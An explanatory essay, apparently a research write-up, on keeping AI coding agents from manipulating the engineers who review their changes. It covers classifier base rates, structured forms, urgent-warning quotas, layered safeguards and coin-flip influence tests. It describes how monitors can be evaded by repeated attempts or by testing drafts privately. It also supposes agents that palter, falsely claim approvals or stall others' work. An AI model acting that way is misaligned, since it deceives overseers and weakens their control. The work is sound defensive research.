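An accuracy rule applies to each claim separately, but the reader acts on the conclusion. Costello and colleagues distinguish the "local" truth of each claim from the "global" truth of the whole argument. Using true statements to create a false impression is called paltering.

Suppose an agent proposes a change to a shop's database. It writes that the change took 40 seconds on a copy of the data, that all 212 tests passed, and that one command will reverse it. All three claims are true, and a fact-checker would confirm them. But the agent leaves out that the command also deletes every order placed since the change. To catch the omission, the fact-checker would have to work out what the command does to new orders, which means doing the engineer's review.

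An accuracy rule probably helps less in oversight than it did with conspiracy theories. Fact-checking rated 91% of those theories as false, so the model had to argue against most of the accurate evidence. When an engineer chooses between two reasonable designs, many true arguments support each. The agent that chose sides by coin flip didn't need to lie to sway the analysts.

Honest advocacy doesn't break the rule either. The agent that proposed deleting an old function made no false claim and hid nothing, because it couldn't see the billing script that still depended on the function. A company can make paltering harder by requiring each description to include the best argument against the change, but an agent still can't disclose a problem it doesn't know about.

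### Why most alarms are false

Classifier tests usually contain far more manipulation than real traffic does. Suppose that one message in 1,000 is manipulative, and that a classifier catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of harmless messages. Out of 100,000 messages, it would catch 90 of the 100 manipulative ones and wrongly flag 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of the 5,085 flagged messages, or 1.8%, would be manipulative.

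In general, the share of alarms that are real is

db / (db + f(1 − b))

where b is the base rate, d is the share of manipulative messages that the classifier catches, and f is the share of harmless ones that it flags. The table compares this classifier with a stricter one and with the error rates from the dismissable warnings in *AI Watchdog*, taking the script as correct:

| Manipulative messages | 90% caught, 5% false positives | 90% caught, 1% false positives | *AI Watchdog*: 87% caught, 23% false positives |
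|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 67% | 91% | 30% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 48% | 3.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | 8.3% | 0.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 0.9% | 0.04% |

If one message in 1,000 is manipulative, the classifier can flag only about one harmless message in 1,100 for half of its alarms to be real. None of the published results comes close to that rate.

The classifier in the example is still useful. A flagged message is about 18 times as likely to be manipulative as an average one, and by rechecking the flagged 5% of its messages, a team would examine 90% of the manipulative ones. But a team that receives 50 descriptions a day would get two or three alarms a day and a real one about once a month. After dismissing 50 false alarms in a row, an engineer may well dismiss the real one.

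### Why repeated attempts get through

A detection rate describes one message, but an agent can send many. If each attempt has an independent chance e of evading the classifier, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 10% chance of evading the classifier, the chance that at least one succeeds is 52% after seven attempts and 90% after 22. If the classifier caught 99% of attempts instead of 90%, the agent would need 230 attempts to reach a 90% chance. A message that evades the classifier still has to persuade the engineer. But obvious cues of manipulation don't reliably make a message more persuasive, so removing them may not weaken it much.

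This calculation assumes that an alarm only stops the message. If the first alarm also ended the agent's work on that change, the chance of evasion would stay at 10%. But a company would struggle to maintain that policy when 98% of alarms are false, because it would discard 5% of its harmless changes. The low base rate therefore makes repeated attempts more dangerous, because it discourages the company from acting on any single alarm.

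Counting alarms is a better response. An agent that makes 22 attempts at manipulation will set off about 20 alarms, while 22 harmless messages will set off about one. If three successive versions of a description all trigger an alarm, the chance that the agent is manipulating rises from 0.1% to 85%, assuming the classifier's errors are independent. Often they aren't, because a harmless phrase that triggers the classifier once will probably trigger it again, and the chance is then lower than 85%.

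Counting alarms fails if the agent can test its drafts in private. The classifier in *AI Watchdog* was an openly available model with a short set of instructions. An agent that could run a copy could rewrite a description until it passed, and the company would see only one message and no alarms.

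## What an overseer loses when the channel is narrow

Suppose a ticket asks a coding agent to make a shop's system delete its log files after 7 days instead of 90, to save storage. The agent makes the change and fills in its form honestly. The tests pass, no customer records change, and one command restores the old setting. But while reading the project, the agent found a note that the fraud team searches 60 days of logs whenever it investigates a stolen card. The form has no box for that, so the engineer approves the change without learning about the note, and the fraud team finds out after the logs have been deleted.

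The loss of warnings like this is the main objection to channel restriction. Overseers also lose the chance to ask why a change was made, as reviewers often do. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), 31% of human reviewers' comments on human-written code were about understanding it, compared with 17% for agent-written code. Agents' changes may need less explaining, or reviewers may not expect a useful answer from an agent. Either way, a strict form would have no place for about one in six of the comments reviewers make on agents' code.

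### What an explanation adds to a bare answer

A form gives the engineer the model's answer but not its reasons. Several experiments have compared an answer alone with an answer plus reasons, and the reasons added surprisingly little.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, had 320 people predict from a short table of facts whether a student had passed a course, or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw an AI prediction, and three-quarters also saw a written explanation of it. The explanations made people follow the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, and had no measurable effect on accuracy. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, found a similar result in a field experiment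 with 228 evaluators. AI recommendations improved their screening decisions, but adding a written rationale made them comply more often without improving the decisions further.

Explanations did no better in medicine. Clinicians who diagnosed skin conditions did best when they saw only the AI's prediction, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*. In a trial with 111 medical students, misleading explanations made diagnoses less accurate, while correct ones did not significantly improve them (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026, *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*).

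This weakens the objection for routine changes. But people in these experiments mostly already had the evidence, as a table or a picture, and the explanation only interpreted it. The note about the fraud team gives the engineer new evidence. A designer should therefore worry more about losing facts the engineer wouldn't otherwise see than about losing the agent's argument for a change.

Orson Xu, who led the skin study, says in MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that the people who could gain most from AI are often the ones it is most likely to mislead. An engineer who needs an explanation of thirty unfamiliar files is probably in that position.

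### Hearing the other side

The best evidence for a wider channel comes from debate, in which two models argue opposite sides and a person decides between them. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion and supercomputers. Participants chose which of two statements was true and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Some then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of up to 100 words. Others questioned a single copy that argued for one of the statements, which might be the false one. Everyone then chose again, without looking anything up.

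| | Single adviser (80 people) | Debate (92 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 51.3% | 41.3% |
| Right after | 48.8% | 57.6% |
| Switched from wrong to right | 20.0% | 20.7% |
| Switched from right to wrong | 22.5% | 4.3% |
| Average confidence, before and after | 57 and 73 | 58 and 68 |

About a fifth of each group switched from wrong to right, so the debate was no better than the single adviser at correcting people, but it misled far fewer of them. Of the people who started out right, the single adviser talked 18 of 41 into the wrong answer, whereas only 4 of 38 abandoned their answer after a debate. The single adviser also raised people's confidence more, although their accuracy didn't improve.

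The improvement from 41.3% to 57.6% was statistically significant, but with 92 people, 57.6% is not clearly better than chance. The starting point was low partly because about half the participants held a false belief about the wider subject. The debaters were also not trained to win debates, as an adaptive model might be.

Combining several people's judgments helped more. Carro and colleagues grouped participants who had read the same debate into threes and weighted each vote by the person's confidence. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss a debate after reading it did not improve accuracy (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after). For an important change, a company would do better to collect separate votes than to hold a meeting.

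Results were mixed when AI models did the judging. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, which could be chance, and Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. Carro and colleagues think debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and the larger models probably knew many of the answers already. The results show that a company can't assume a debate will improve an AI judge's verdict. They don't show that people make better judges, since the larger models were still right far more often than the people were.

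In code review, a second model could write the case against each large change, at the same length as the agent's case for it. The engineer would get far more information than a form provides, but neither model could overwhelm them with text. If the second model searched the project itself, it might also find the note about the fraud team.

### Asking a model to defend its answer

The simplest way to test a model's explanation is to question the model. In *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, Walsh describes how consultants at Boston Consulting Group tried this with GPT-4 while choosing which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to recommend for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts from 72 consultants.

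When the consultants asked GPT-4 to justify its recommendation, it first produced more statistics in support. If they pressed further, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but kept its conclusion. If they still weren't satisfied, it combined claims about its credibility with more argument and more rapport. One of the tactics was to flood the user with data and analysis they hadn't asked for, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?*

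These findings are about GPT-4, an older model that dates from 2023, as Downes (2026) points out. Downes also doubts that the task had a correct answer, and if it didn't, defending the recommendation wasn't necessarily a fault. The apparent escalation may also be partly due to who kept asking, since a consultant who got a satisfactory answer had no reason to press on. Accounts of the study differ on its size. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives 244 consultants, and the discrepancy may be because only 72 of them challenged the model.

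Still, Carro and colleagues' single adviser was a much newer model, and people who could question it became more confident but no more accurate. That model was instructed to persuade, while GPT-4 presumably was not. Neither study shows that questions are useless, but both are reasons not to rely only on the model under review for answers. The consultant study recommends checking facts outside the chat and having a separate model criticise the output. For example, an engineer who doubts that a function handles an empty list should run it on one.

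### Restricting drug sales visits

Medicine offers a large real-world case of keeping persuaders away from decision-makers. Drug companies send sales representatives to doctors to promote particular drugs, a practice called detailing. Between 2006 and 2012, some US academic medical centres restricted these visits.

*Association Between Academic Medical Center Pharmaceutical Detailing Policies and Physician Prescribing* (Larkin, Ang and colleagues, 2017) compared 2,126 doctors at 19 academic medical centres that restricted how drug representatives could promote to doctors with 24,593 similar doctors whose employers had no such policy. It analysed 16.1 million prescriptions from before and after the restrictions. Promoted drugs had held an average of 19.3% of the market for their type of drug, and the policies were associated with a fall of 1.67 percentage points, or about 9% of that share.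 The market share of drugs that representatives weren't promoting rose by 0.84 points, from 14.2%.

Partial restrictions seem to have achieved little. Prescribing changed significantly at eight of the eleven centres that limited gifts, restricted representatives' access to the buildings and enforced the rules, but at only one of the eight centres that left out at least one of these measures. This fits the lesson from email that senders use whatever path stays open. However, the centres chose their own policies and may have differed in other ways.

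The study by Larkin and colleagues is weaker evidence about AI than its sample size suggests. The policies restricted gifts, which a coding agent doesn't give, as well as conversations, so nobody can tell how much of the effect came from doctors hearing fewer sales pitches. The study also measured what doctors prescribed, not whether their patients did better.

The restrictions may also have had a downside. *Barriers and facilitators to the uptake of new medicines into clinical practice*, a systematic review, reports that uptake of new medicines was lower and slower in places that restricted drug marketing. Some doctors named drug representatives as one of their main sources of information about new drugs. Slower uptake is good when a new drug is no better than the old one, but it also delays drugs that are better. Similarly, blocking an agent's message might stop a sales pitch or a true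 warning.

Some health systems use academic detailing, in which a visitor with no commercial interest discusses the evidence with a doctor one to one. *Academic Detailing Interventions and Evidence-Based Prescribing* describes this as an effective strategy that deliberately copies the format of a sales visit. The equivalent in code review would be an explanation from an engineer or a model that gains nothing if the change is approved.

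### When a conversation makes judgment worse

Free conversation can mislead people even when nobody is trying to persuade them. In *Belief in the unstructured interview*, Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013) asked 76 students to predict other students' grade averages for one semester. Each participant interviewed one student for 20 minutes. In one condition they could ask anything, and in the other two they could ask only questions with two possible answers. Most also predicted the average of a second student they hadn't met. For each prediction, they had the student's earlier grades and knew these were the best available statistical predictor.

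Predictions correlated with the real grades at 0.61 without an interview and 0.31 with one (a perfect prediction would score 1). Copying the earlier grades would have scored 0.65. The interviews apparently gave people so many impressions that they made less use of the earlier grades.

The participants couldn't tell that the interviews weren't helping. In one condition, the interviewee secretly switched halfway through to answering yes or no by an arbitrary rule based on the letters in the question. Participants rated these interviews no less informative than honest ones. When Dana and colleagues described the options to another 169 students, 57% preferred an interview with random answers to no interview.

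The harm didn't appear in a second experiment, in which 64 students watched recorded interviews instead of conducting them. Their predictions were about equally poor with an interview (0.28) and without one (0.26). The first experiment also involved only seven grade averages, and the participants weren't professional interviewers. Most importantly for an overseer, the harm depends on there being strong evidence for the conversation to distract from. Good test results might be such evidence in code review, but an engineer judging whether a design will be easy to maintain has nothing comparable.

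The problem also seems to be the lack of structure more than the questions themselves. Sinclair (2023), in *Applicants’ Faith in Recruiters’ Intuition Predicts Process Favorability*, notes that structured interviews still rank highest among hiring methods after researchers revised their estimates. This supports giving engineers a fixed list of questions to ask the agent.

Dana and colleagues also consider the best argument for free conversation, that it might reveal a rare fact that outweighs everything else. The psychologist Paul Meehl called such facts "broken legs", because someone with a broken leg won't do what a statistical rule predicts. Dana and colleagues accept that an interview could in theory be worth having for these cases alone, even if it made ordinary predictions slightly worse, but they doubt that interviewers can tell real broken legs from false ones. The note about the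 fraud team is a broken leg, and an exception to the form should let such facts through without allowing free conversation again.

### Putting private contact on the record

Courts have a similar problem, since a judge has to listen to people who want to win. The American Bar Association's Model Code of Judicial Conduct generally forbids private contact with a judge about a pending case. It allows contact about scheduling, administrative matters and emergencies, but only if the contact doesn't concern the substance of the case and gives nobody an advantage. The judge then has to promptly tell the other parties what the message contained and let them respond. A judge who accidentally receives an improper message also has to disclose it promptly and let the other parties respond.

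The US Administrative Procedure Act similarly requires an official who receives a private message about the merits of a formal proceeding to put it on the public record, or to file a note of what was said if the message was spoken. The FCC is more relaxed in many of its proceedings, allowing private meetings but generally requiring visitors to file a summary within two business days.

Courts make temporary exceptions for emergencies. A US federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order before the other side knows about the request, but only if sworn facts show that immediate and irreparable harm would otherwise follow. The order normally expires within 14 days, and the other side can ask the judge to lift it sooner.

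Like other channel restrictions, these rules don't depend on detecting manipulation, and they still let a party say something important. But they exist largely for fairness, and their long use doesn't show how much they improve decisions. They also rely on an opponent who has a reason to look for flaws in what was said. A coding agent's change usually has no such opponent, so the company has to appoint one.

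### A procedure for urgent warnings

The form can have one extra box, marked "urgent warning". Ticking it puts the change on hold and lets the agent write up to 100 words, with a link to the evidence. The text goes to a duty engineer from another team, not to the engineer reviewing the change.

The duty engineer can keep the hold in place and turn the warning into a question that someone can answer without the agent. For the log files, the question would be "Does anyone use logs older than seven days?", and the fraud team could answer it in a minute. The duty engineer has read the agent's free text, so they have no say in approving the change. The reviewing engineer decides after seeing the question and the fraud team's answer, but not the warning.

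When a warning can't be turned into a question that a test or a colleague can settle, two other engineers decide in place of the reviewing engineer. They read the warning alongside a reply of the same length from a second model and vote separately. The change goes ahead only if both approve. The system records every warning, question and reply, and anyone on the team can read them after the decision.

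If the danger is already under way, for example because a running job is deleting records, waiting for a vote could be worse than acting on a false alarm. The duty engineer can then take a step from a short list of reversible actions, such as pausing the job. The step expires after a fixed time, perhaps 24 hours, unless an engineer who hasn't read the warning renews it.

A warning can delay or stop the agent's change but can never speed it up, so an agent that wants approval gains little by sending one. The agent could still misuse warnings to stall someone else's change or to suggest that only its own next change will fix the problem. The company can limit stalling by accepting warnings only about the agent's own work or a danger already under way. Misleading suggestions are harder to prevent, because the agent still has some influence over which question the duty engineer asks, though this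 influence is much weaker than a direct argument to the person who approves the change.

#### Setting the quota

Without a limit, the agent could tick the box on every change, and free text would become the ordinary channel again. The limit has to be low enough to prevent this but high enough that genuine warnings rarely exceed it. If genuine warnings arise independently at an average of λ per month, the chance that a month brings more than q of them is

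P = 1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ^q/q!)

A team that reviews 50 changes per working day handles about 1,000 a month. Suppose one change in 500 involves a danger that the form doesn't cover, so that λ is 2. A quota of five warnings a month would be too small in about 1.7% of months, or roughly once every five years. Free text would accompany at most 0.5% of changes. A quota of three would be too small in about 14% of months. The company can estimate λ by counting past incidents that involved a danger no box on the form would have caught.

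The quota should cover the whole team, because a separate allowance of five for each of 20 agents would permit 100 warnings a month. Warnings that turn out to be true should count toward the quota too, or an agent could gain extra access by reporting trivial problems.

Once the agents have used up the quota, ticking the box still puts the change on hold, but the text stays sealed until a manager has reviewed that month's earlier warnings. The manager can release the text to the duty engineer. A sixth warning about a running job should go to the manager at once. If several warnings concern the same kind of danger, the manager adds a box for it to the form. For example, a "shortens how long we keep data" box would have sent the log change to the fraud team without any free text.

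## Combining the safeguards and testing them against an adaptive model

The procedure for urgent warnings works only if warnings are rare, so other safeguards have to handle almost everything else. For code review, a complete scheme has six layers, in this order:

| Layer | What it does | Failure it should catch |
|---|---|---|
| Closed channels | Block every path to the engineer except the code, the form and the warning box | Persuasion outside the review, such as a chat message or a rewritten ticket |
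| Signed messages | Tie each message to its source and to one version of the change | Invented sign-offs, or genuine test results copied from another change |
| Fixed form | Limits the agent to set answers | Long arguments, flattery, and wording aimed at one engineer |
| Automated checks | Compare the agent's answers with the code and the test records | False statements of fact |
| Classifier | Scores whatever free text remains | Pressure and one-sided argument in warnings and code comments |
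| Second reviewer | Decides the exceptions | Harm that someone can see only by thinking about what the change will do |

Suppose the agent speeds up a shop's checkout by saving each price for an hour instead of looking it up for every customer. It marks the change as safe to merge and answers "no" to the form's question about stored data. It also claims in a code comment that the payments team has approved the idea. The review system hides the comment until the engineer has recorded a first view, and it shows no approval because the payments team never signed one. An automated check finds that the change saves prices to a new file, which contradicts the agent's answer on the form, and sends the change back.

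If the agent corrects its answer and resubmits, the form is accurate. But the shop could still charge the wrong price for up to an hour after a sale ends, and no automated layer will detect the error unless a test covers it. The engineer has to think of this problem, but at least they can do so without reading an argument for approval.

### Why the layers come in this order

If a message has to pass every layer, the order of the layers affects how much work each one has and who reads the agent's words, but not the message's chance of getting through.

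The layers that ignore content come first because they leave the classifier much less to judge. If a classifier with a 5% false positive rate read descriptions of 1,000 changes a month, it would raise about 50 false alarms. If only 50 of those changes carried free text, it would raise two or three, few enough to investigate. Signing has to come before the automated checks because a check that relies on a forged test record would accept the forgery as real.

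The automated checks should use evidence that the agent didn't produce. Some engineers in Rahman and colleagues' survey said that tests and explanations supplied by an AI need checking themselves. Reviewers catch some inaccurate descriptions without help. In Gong and colleagues' data, projects accepted 28.3% of the changes whose descriptions badly mismatched the code, compared with 80.0% of the others, but 115 changes with badly mismatched descriptions were still accepted.

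Human review comes last because people's time is the most expensive and because the scheme is meant to protect them. A second reviewer adds little if both people read the same persuasive text. When a large change needs an explanation, one engineer can read the explanation while the other uses only the code, the form and the test results. The change goes ahead only if both approve.

### When two layers are better than one

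Using several protections so that safety survives the failure of one is called defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues for it on the grounds that no single AI safety technique is reliable enough alone. How much it helps depends on whether the protections fail at the same time:

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

If layers A and B each miss 10% of manipulative messages and their failures are independent, together they miss 10% × 10% = 1%. If B misses half of the messages that A missed, they miss 5%. If they miss exactly the same messages, they still miss 10%, so adding B to A gives no extra protection.

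Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested safeguards alone and in pairs on 560 harmful actions that an AI agent might propose. Fixed rules missed 13.4% of the actions and an AI judge missed 10.5%. Together they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their failures were independent. But two AI judges that each missed 10.5% together missed 5.2%, almost five times the expected 1.1%. The test used actions rather than messages, but the result supports pairing a classifier with fixed rules before adding a second classifier.

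Even a small shared weakness can matter more than the quality of the layers. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), on safety at particle physics laboratories, describes a simple model of this:

P(both fail) = c + (1 − c) × q₁ × q₂

If a common cause defeats both layers of safeguards 2% of the time, and each layer otherwise fails independently 10% of the time, both fail about 3% of the time. Cutting each layer's independent failure rate to 1% reduces this only to about 2%, because the common cause still defeats both.

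An unclear definition could make several safeguards in code review fail together. If nobody has decided whether saved prices count as "stored data", the form, the automated check and the engineer may all get the answer wrong. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI agents write 48 versions of the same program and ran them on a million test cases. At least two versions failed together in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent, and many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Redundancy still helped a lot, as a majority vote among three versions cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

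Another common cause is similarity between AI models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models made more of the same errors if they shared a developer or base architecture, or were individually accurate. Buying the classifier from a different company than the agent is therefore sensible, but it may not help much. Yang found no clear benefit from mixing vendors once the records reliably showed which model gave each answer. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends measuring independence directly, and again after every model update.

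To measure how much each layer adds, a company can run the same labelled messages through all the layers, then remove one layer at a time and count how many more messages get through. A layer's accuracy on its own is a poor guide to how much it adds. In Yang's study, extra rules cut the rule set's miss rate by a fifth but caught nothing that three AI judges had all missed. A crude blocklist missed 86% of harmful actions by itself, yet it caught two or three that all three judges had missed.

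Referring a message to a person should count as catching it only if that person then stops it. One of Yang's judges missed 1.4% of harmful actions if its referrals to a human counted as catches, but 9.8% if they didn't.

Adding layers also adds false alarms. By Gong and colleagues' published rates, only about five of the 42 badly mismatched descriptions in their sample of 600 got past both detectors, close to the four expected if the detectors' misses were independent. But a team investigating everything that either detector flagged would have had to check about 400 of the 600 descriptions.

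#### What adaptation does to the multiplication

These rates all describe messages that nobody designed to pass both layers. An adaptive sender searches for messages that will pass both, so, as Yang warns, independent failures on ordinary examples are no protection against it. A sender trying variations at random would have an even chance of success within 69 attempts if the layers together missed 1% of messages, or within 13 if they missed 5.2%. A sender that learns from each rejection would need fewer attempts.

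A limit of three attempts would reduce the random sender's chance to 3% or 15%, respectively. The company should also avoid revealing which layer stopped a message, because if it did, the agent could solve one problem at a time. It should still report factual errors on the form so that the agent can correct them.

### Measuring influence with a coin flip

Counting alarms can't show whether the agent still influences approvals, and engineers' own impressions are unreliable. In Kalla's field experiment, people whose chatbot quietly argued with them were slightly more likely to say it was trying to persuade them, although their views hardly changed. In contrast, the coding agent strongly influenced the analysts who worked with it, but few of them noticed. A test should therefore measure engineers' decisions. Gausen similarly argues against relying on automated scores of how persuasive a message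 looks, because its effect also depends on the reader.

For each test change, the review system flips a coin to decide the agent's lean, meaning whether the agent favours approving the change or sending it back. The agent then makes its case through whatever channels the scheme allows. Since the coin flip has nothing to do with the code, the changes in the two groups should be equally good on average. The agent's influence is

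approval rate when it favours approval − approval rate when it favours rejection

If engineers approve 55% of changes in one group and 45% in the other, the agent's lean has shifted the approval rate by 10 percentage points, even if no one noticed.

Without the coin flip, good advice and persuasion can look the same. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, programmers agreed with an AI's recommendation 67% of the time when it gave no reasons and 89% of the time when it did. But every recommendation matched the real project's decision, so the reasons may have persuaded people, informed them, or both. Adding detailed notes beside the code produced the highest stated trust but only 77% agreement, which is another reason not to measure influence with a questionnaire.

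The test should include both sound and faulty changes, with separate results for each, because approving a faulty change does the most damage. Engineers should review the changes in a copy of the project, so that no approved change can reach customers.

#### How many decisions the test needs

The usual approximation for the number of decisions in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

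The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of a false alarm when the lean has no effect, and the 0.84 sets the test's power, the chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size, at 80%. For approval rates of 45% and 55%, n is about 390 per group, or 780 decisions in total. If one in ten of a team's 50 daily reviews is a test, collecting them takes 156 working days. A 30-point difference would need only about 40 decisions per group, and a 2-point difference about 9,800.

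The formula assumes independent decisions, but one engineer's decisions tend to resemble each other. If each engineer stays in one group and makes m decisions, the required number of decisions grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between decisions by the same engineer. In the trial described in *Efficacy of a web- and text messaging-based intervention to reduce problem drinking*, an expected ten students per school class and an expected correlation of 0.05 raised the required sample from 322 students per group to 467. The same factor of 1.45 would raise 390 decisions to about 565.

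Flipping the coin separately for each change avoids much of this increase, because strict and lenient engineers then appear in both groups. It can even reduce the sample needed. *A novel counterbalanced implementation study design* gives a worked example in which comparing conditions within clusters cut the requirement from 107 clusters per group to 50. But engineers also differ in how readily they follow the agent, and one message may affect how they read the next, so planning for fewer than 390 decisions per group would be unwise.

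Failing to find a difference doesn't prove there is none. If both groups of 390 approved half of their changes, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would still run from about −7 to +7 percentage points. The company should decide in advance how much influence it can tolerate and pass the scheme only if the whole interval lies below that limit.

#### Keeping the coin flip fair

Small mistakes can spoil the random assignment. The code-review experiment used a faulty shuffle that paired some tasks with some conditions more often than others. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who waited three minutes without finding a human partner were moved to the AI group, where they made up 47% of the decision-makers. They may have differed from the people who found a partner, for example in when they took part.

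The review system should therefore record each coin flip before the agent writes anything. The analysis should keep every change in its original group, even if the agent didn't follow its assigned lean or the engineer skipped the message. The company should separately count how often the message reached its reader. Kalla's team expected nearly everyone in the quiet-persuasion group to encounter the argument, but 40% never did.

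### Repeating the test after the model has adapted

A small difference might mean that the scheme works, or only that this agent isn't very persuasive. To tell these apart, the company needs a comparison group in which the same agent can write unrestricted messages. A second coin flip decides whether each change goes through the scheme, which gives four groups. The benefit of the scheme is the effect of the lean without it minus the effect with it. Detecting a 10-point benefit takes about 780 decisions in each group, or 3,100 altogether. So many are needed because both effects are uncertain, and subtracting one from the other combines their uncertainty.

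The company then lets a separate copy of the model adapt by telling it how the scheme works and training it on practice reviews, rewarding it when the decision matches its assigned lean. The copy should have no access to live projects, and nothing it learns should go into the working agent. The training should stop after a fixed number of attempts, such as 10,000 practice reviews, because a report that the safeguards held up is much more informative when it states how many attempts they withstood.

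The next coin-flip test uses the adapted copy, new changes and, if possible, engineers who weren't in the practice reviews. If the lean now has a larger effect, the company repairs the scheme and lets the model adapt again before retesting. Testing right after the repair would repeat a weakness of the spam filter experiments that gave spammers no chance to respond to retraining. Every round should include the unrestricted group, because without it a fall in influence might only mean that engineers had become more careful. The worst round is a better guide than the average, because a real adaptive sender would keep whatever worked.

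Kalla changed only the chatbot's instructions and notes that further training can make models more persuasive, so tests like this may understate what a model could do. A model may also behave differently if it can tell that it is in a study, a concern that *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) raises about flattery. No number of test rounds can prove that a scheme will work against a more capable model, so the scheme needs to be retested with each new model.

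### Consent and debriefing

The participants are employees, who may find it hard to refuse their manager. Someone outside their reporting line should ask for consent, and the company should promise not to use individual results to judge their performance. An independent ethics committee should review the plan. A committee chaired by independent academics supervised Akbulut and colleagues' experiments at Google DeepMind.

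Engineers should know that, over a stated period, some changes will contain deliberate faults and some messages will come from a model assigned a side to argue, but they don't have to know which changes are tests. Kalla's participants similarly knew that they might encounter persuasive information. The notice may make engineers more careful than usual, so the test could underestimate the agent's influence. Accepting that possible error is reasonable because the alternative is to deceive people about the whole exercise.

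*Honesty in Human Subject Research* explains that the American Psychological Association's ethics code requires researchers to disclose any deception as early as feasible, and no later than the end of data collection, and to let participants withdraw their data. The article points out that nobody can consent to a deception after it has happened, so debriefing can't replace the notice beforehand.

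The debriefing should show each engineer which changes were tests, what the coin flip decided, and where the faults were. It should also correct any false technical claims, which the engineer might otherwise rely on in later work. Akbulut and colleagues used a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz to make sure participants understood.

### Signs that the scheme is failing

A steady rise in exceptions is an early warning. Engineers may push for exceptions as much as the agent does. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports a survey about changes that had already passed automated tests. For all eight types of change, reviewers were less willing to accept AI-written changes without further explanation than human-written ones, although the order of the questions may have exaggerated the gap. The company should record who starts each exception and why, so that it can add recurring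 questions to the form.

Free text can also get into fields that should hold only fixed answers. Someone might add an "other" box to the reason codes, or the agent might create files whose names read like sentences. Software can reject any answer that isn't on the list, and a monthly count of the distinct values in each field will show whether a list has grown. Each addition increases the form's channel capacity, so the company should recalculate that capacity whenever the form changes.

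Ordinary software updates often open new channels. A new dashboard might display the agent's notes, or a chat tool might start summarising its work. The company can repeat the search for a planted nonsense word after each update and close any channel that isn't on the original list.

The most direct sign is that approvals follow the side the agent favors. Between full tests, the company can monitor this without assigning the agent a side, by hiding its verdict on a random half of changes. Suppose that, among changes the agent marked as safe to merge, engineers approve 80% when they see the verdict and 70% when they don't, so seeing it raises approvals by 10 percentage points. The verdict may be right, so the company should also compare what share of approved changes from each half it later has to undo. If the approval gap widens from month to month while the agent's verdicts become no more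 accurate, engineers are probably checking less and trusting the agent more.
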